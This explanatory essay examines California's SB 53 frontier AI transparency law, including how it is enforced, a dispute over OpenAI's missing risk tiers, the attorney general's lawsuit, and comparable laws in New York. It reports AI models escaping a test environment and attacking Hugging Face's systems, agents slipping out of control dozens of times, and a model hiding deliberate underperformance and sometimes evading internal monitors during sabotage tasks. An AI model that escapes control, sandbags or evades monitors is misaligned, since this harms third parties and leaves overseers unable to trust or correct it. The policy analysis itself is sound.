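California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It concerns catastrophic risks, which Brookings, a research institute, summarises as outcomes that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, developers that build the most powerful models and have annual revenues above $500 million must publish a framework for managing these risks and a transparency report for each model they release. Developers with less revenue but equally large models have lighter duties.

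Developers can meet the transparency report requirement with a system card or model card that already contains the required information, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Large developers must also send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. The public doesn't automatically see these assessments. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the company is following its framework.

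That prohibition matters because the economic theory of disclosure assumes that sellers don't lie. But a prohibition deters lying only if someone might discover the lie. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit or create a dedicated regulator. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

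The law also lets each company write the rules it must follow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The study came out just before the law took effect, so its scores are only a baseline for judging the law. The scores may partly reflect how new the field is, as the paper notes, but they suggest a company could follow its framework perfectly and still leave out much of what an older industry would expect.

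### The allegation about OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, titled *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It describes risk tiers from 1 to 3 for every category except manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory.

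In September the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not published a tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project objected particularly to the lack of an assessment for loss of control. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems.

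OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. The system cards for these models do report assessments under the older framework, but the Midas Project noted that this framework has no assessment for loss of control.

The wording of the newer framework partly supports both sides. In it, OpenAI says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reports when a model launches. A reader could reasonably expect a conclusion about loss of control at the launch of Astra. But OpenAI promises to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it doesn't expressly promise to publish the tier itself. It had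 not defined a tier for manipulation, so it could hardly have published one.

The missing tiers matter more in some categories than others. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under the older framework because the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This closely matches the newer framework's tier 3 for cyberattacks, so a reader can infer Astra's likely tier.

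OpenAI's Astra system card doesn't give a tier for loss of control. Tier 2 describes a model that can reliably evade detection by several methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI reports in the card that the model can hide deliberate underperformance when testers push it to do so, and can "sometimes" evade internal monitors during sabotage tasks. A published tier would have shown whether OpenAI considers this reliable evasion. OpenAI published a great deal of relevant evidence, so the omission doesn't mean it ignored the risk, but readers have to draw the conclusion themselves. Even with a tier, they wouldn't have known which safeguards were required, because the framework doesn't specify them for each tier.

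The card's change log up to 29 September lists new appendices and corrected test results, but no added tiers. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegation by early December.

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The Midas Project argued that the Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards for that model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disagreed but called its own wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said the safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. Vague wording can help a company defend itself under a law that holds companies to their own promises.

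### Enforcement after the July incident

Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. Its title page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. No court has yet tested its allegations.

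The attorney general alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, while failing to follow its own policies. He also says that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It allegedly answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If this is right, even an official with legal powers had trouble getting the records needed to check a company's account, and a customer with only the system card could not have checked it.

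The July incident also exposed a gap in the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident triggered none of SB 53's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. In August the company, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. Companies publish transparency reports when they release a model, so the reports are poorly suited to warning anyone about harm a model causes before its release.

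Anyone who wants a stronger law has to decide how officials should check what companies write. SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they know most about their models, while government bodies gain the power to verify the claims. California has so far made much more progress on trust than on verification. The Carnegie report says the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

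Singer and colleagues have relevant expertise but aren't detached observers. One of them helped lead the group behind the original California report and now works at Anthropic, and a member of their advisory group now works at OpenAI.

They also report that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act also requires the largest developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she said it would require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. She said it would also create an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. A permanent office could build the expertise that New York City's department lacked. But all three states' laws could have the same weakness if they rely on frameworks that companies write for themselves.

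### The case for requiring documents

The best argument for a mandate is that without one, companies tend to withhold poor results, for the economic reasons described earlier. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release from SB 53's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, presents the bill as a way to put companies on equal terms by making their voluntary promises mandatory. A careful developer then loses less by being open, because its large competitors have to publish too.

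A required document can also be useful when a company doesn't follow it. OpenAI had to publish a framework, so the Midas Project could compare its releases with a public commitment. Without the framework, critics could have said only that a loss-of-control assessment would be a good idea. In New York, the comptroller's staff found potential violations by reading documents that employers would probably never have posted voluntarily.

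Singer and colleagues add that governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate before they have enough evidence, but serious harm may come first if they wait. Disclosure laws can produce the evidence for better rules later. This is a good reason to start with documents, provided that someone studies them and they don't mostly contain what companies preferred to reveal.

### The costs, and rules that reward form

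Producing the required documents takes extra work. Pennic reported savings of $1.55 billion from the HTI-5 rule, but this figure covers every requirement the rule removed, so it can't be used as the cost of model cards alone. The extra work is probably small for a large AI company that already writes long system cards, but it could matter much more to a small vendor with one hospital product.

A mandate can also make companies promise less. If a company can be fined for breaking its own rules, its lawyers have a reason to keep those rules short and flexible. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues on behalf of the Midas Project that this has already happened at Anthropic. The company had a detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, but shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate, thinner framework to satisfy the law and kept the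 detailed policy voluntary. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

Anthropic says its voluntary policy describes best practice, which may go further than the law. That is a fair reason to keep two documents, and competition may explain the February change better than SB 53 does. But, as Gallagher concludes, an auditor who checked Anthropic against the thinner framework would probably find that it complied, because the framework requires little.

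The fines are also small for these companies. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion. For someone with $100,000, a proportionate fine would be about 14 cents. Bad publicity and the risk of other lawsuits probably matter more to OpenAI than the fine does.

Gallagher would have an independent body write the standards, as in accounting, where companies don't write the rules for their own financial reports. Gallagher also describes the view of Dean Ball, a policy analyst who thinks AI is changing too fast for legislators to set good technical standards, and that leaving companies room to experiment may be a strength of SB 53. An expert body would partly answer his objection because it could change its standards faster than a legislature, but it would still need reliable ways to measure the risks. The Institute for Security and Technology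 warns, in a response to OpenAI's policy proposals, that comparable transparency reports and outside audits depend on evaluation methods and qualified assessors that don't yet exist.

New York City's law shows that an audit requirement alone can have limited effect. The law requires an independent auditor and a fixed measure, the two features that critics most often find missing in California. But it produced few audits, because employers largely decided whether it applied to them and nobody regularly checked their decisions. The city has a similar problem with its own use of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that a separate state audit raised concerns about relying on agencies to report which tools they use.

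Some fixes would take little effort. Gerchick and colleagues recommend collecting audits in one place, standardizing their format and keeping old versions. A city could also require every large employer to file a short declaration that either attaches an audit or states that the employer uses no covered tool. Filing a false declaration, or none at all, would then be a clear violation.

To check the declarations without inspecting every employer, city officials could randomly pick 30 that published no audit and examine how each one uses its hiring software. If one in ten employers in that group were breaking the law, the chance of finding at least one violation would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. The inspections would also give the first rough estimate of how common violations are, which the 391 website searches could not.
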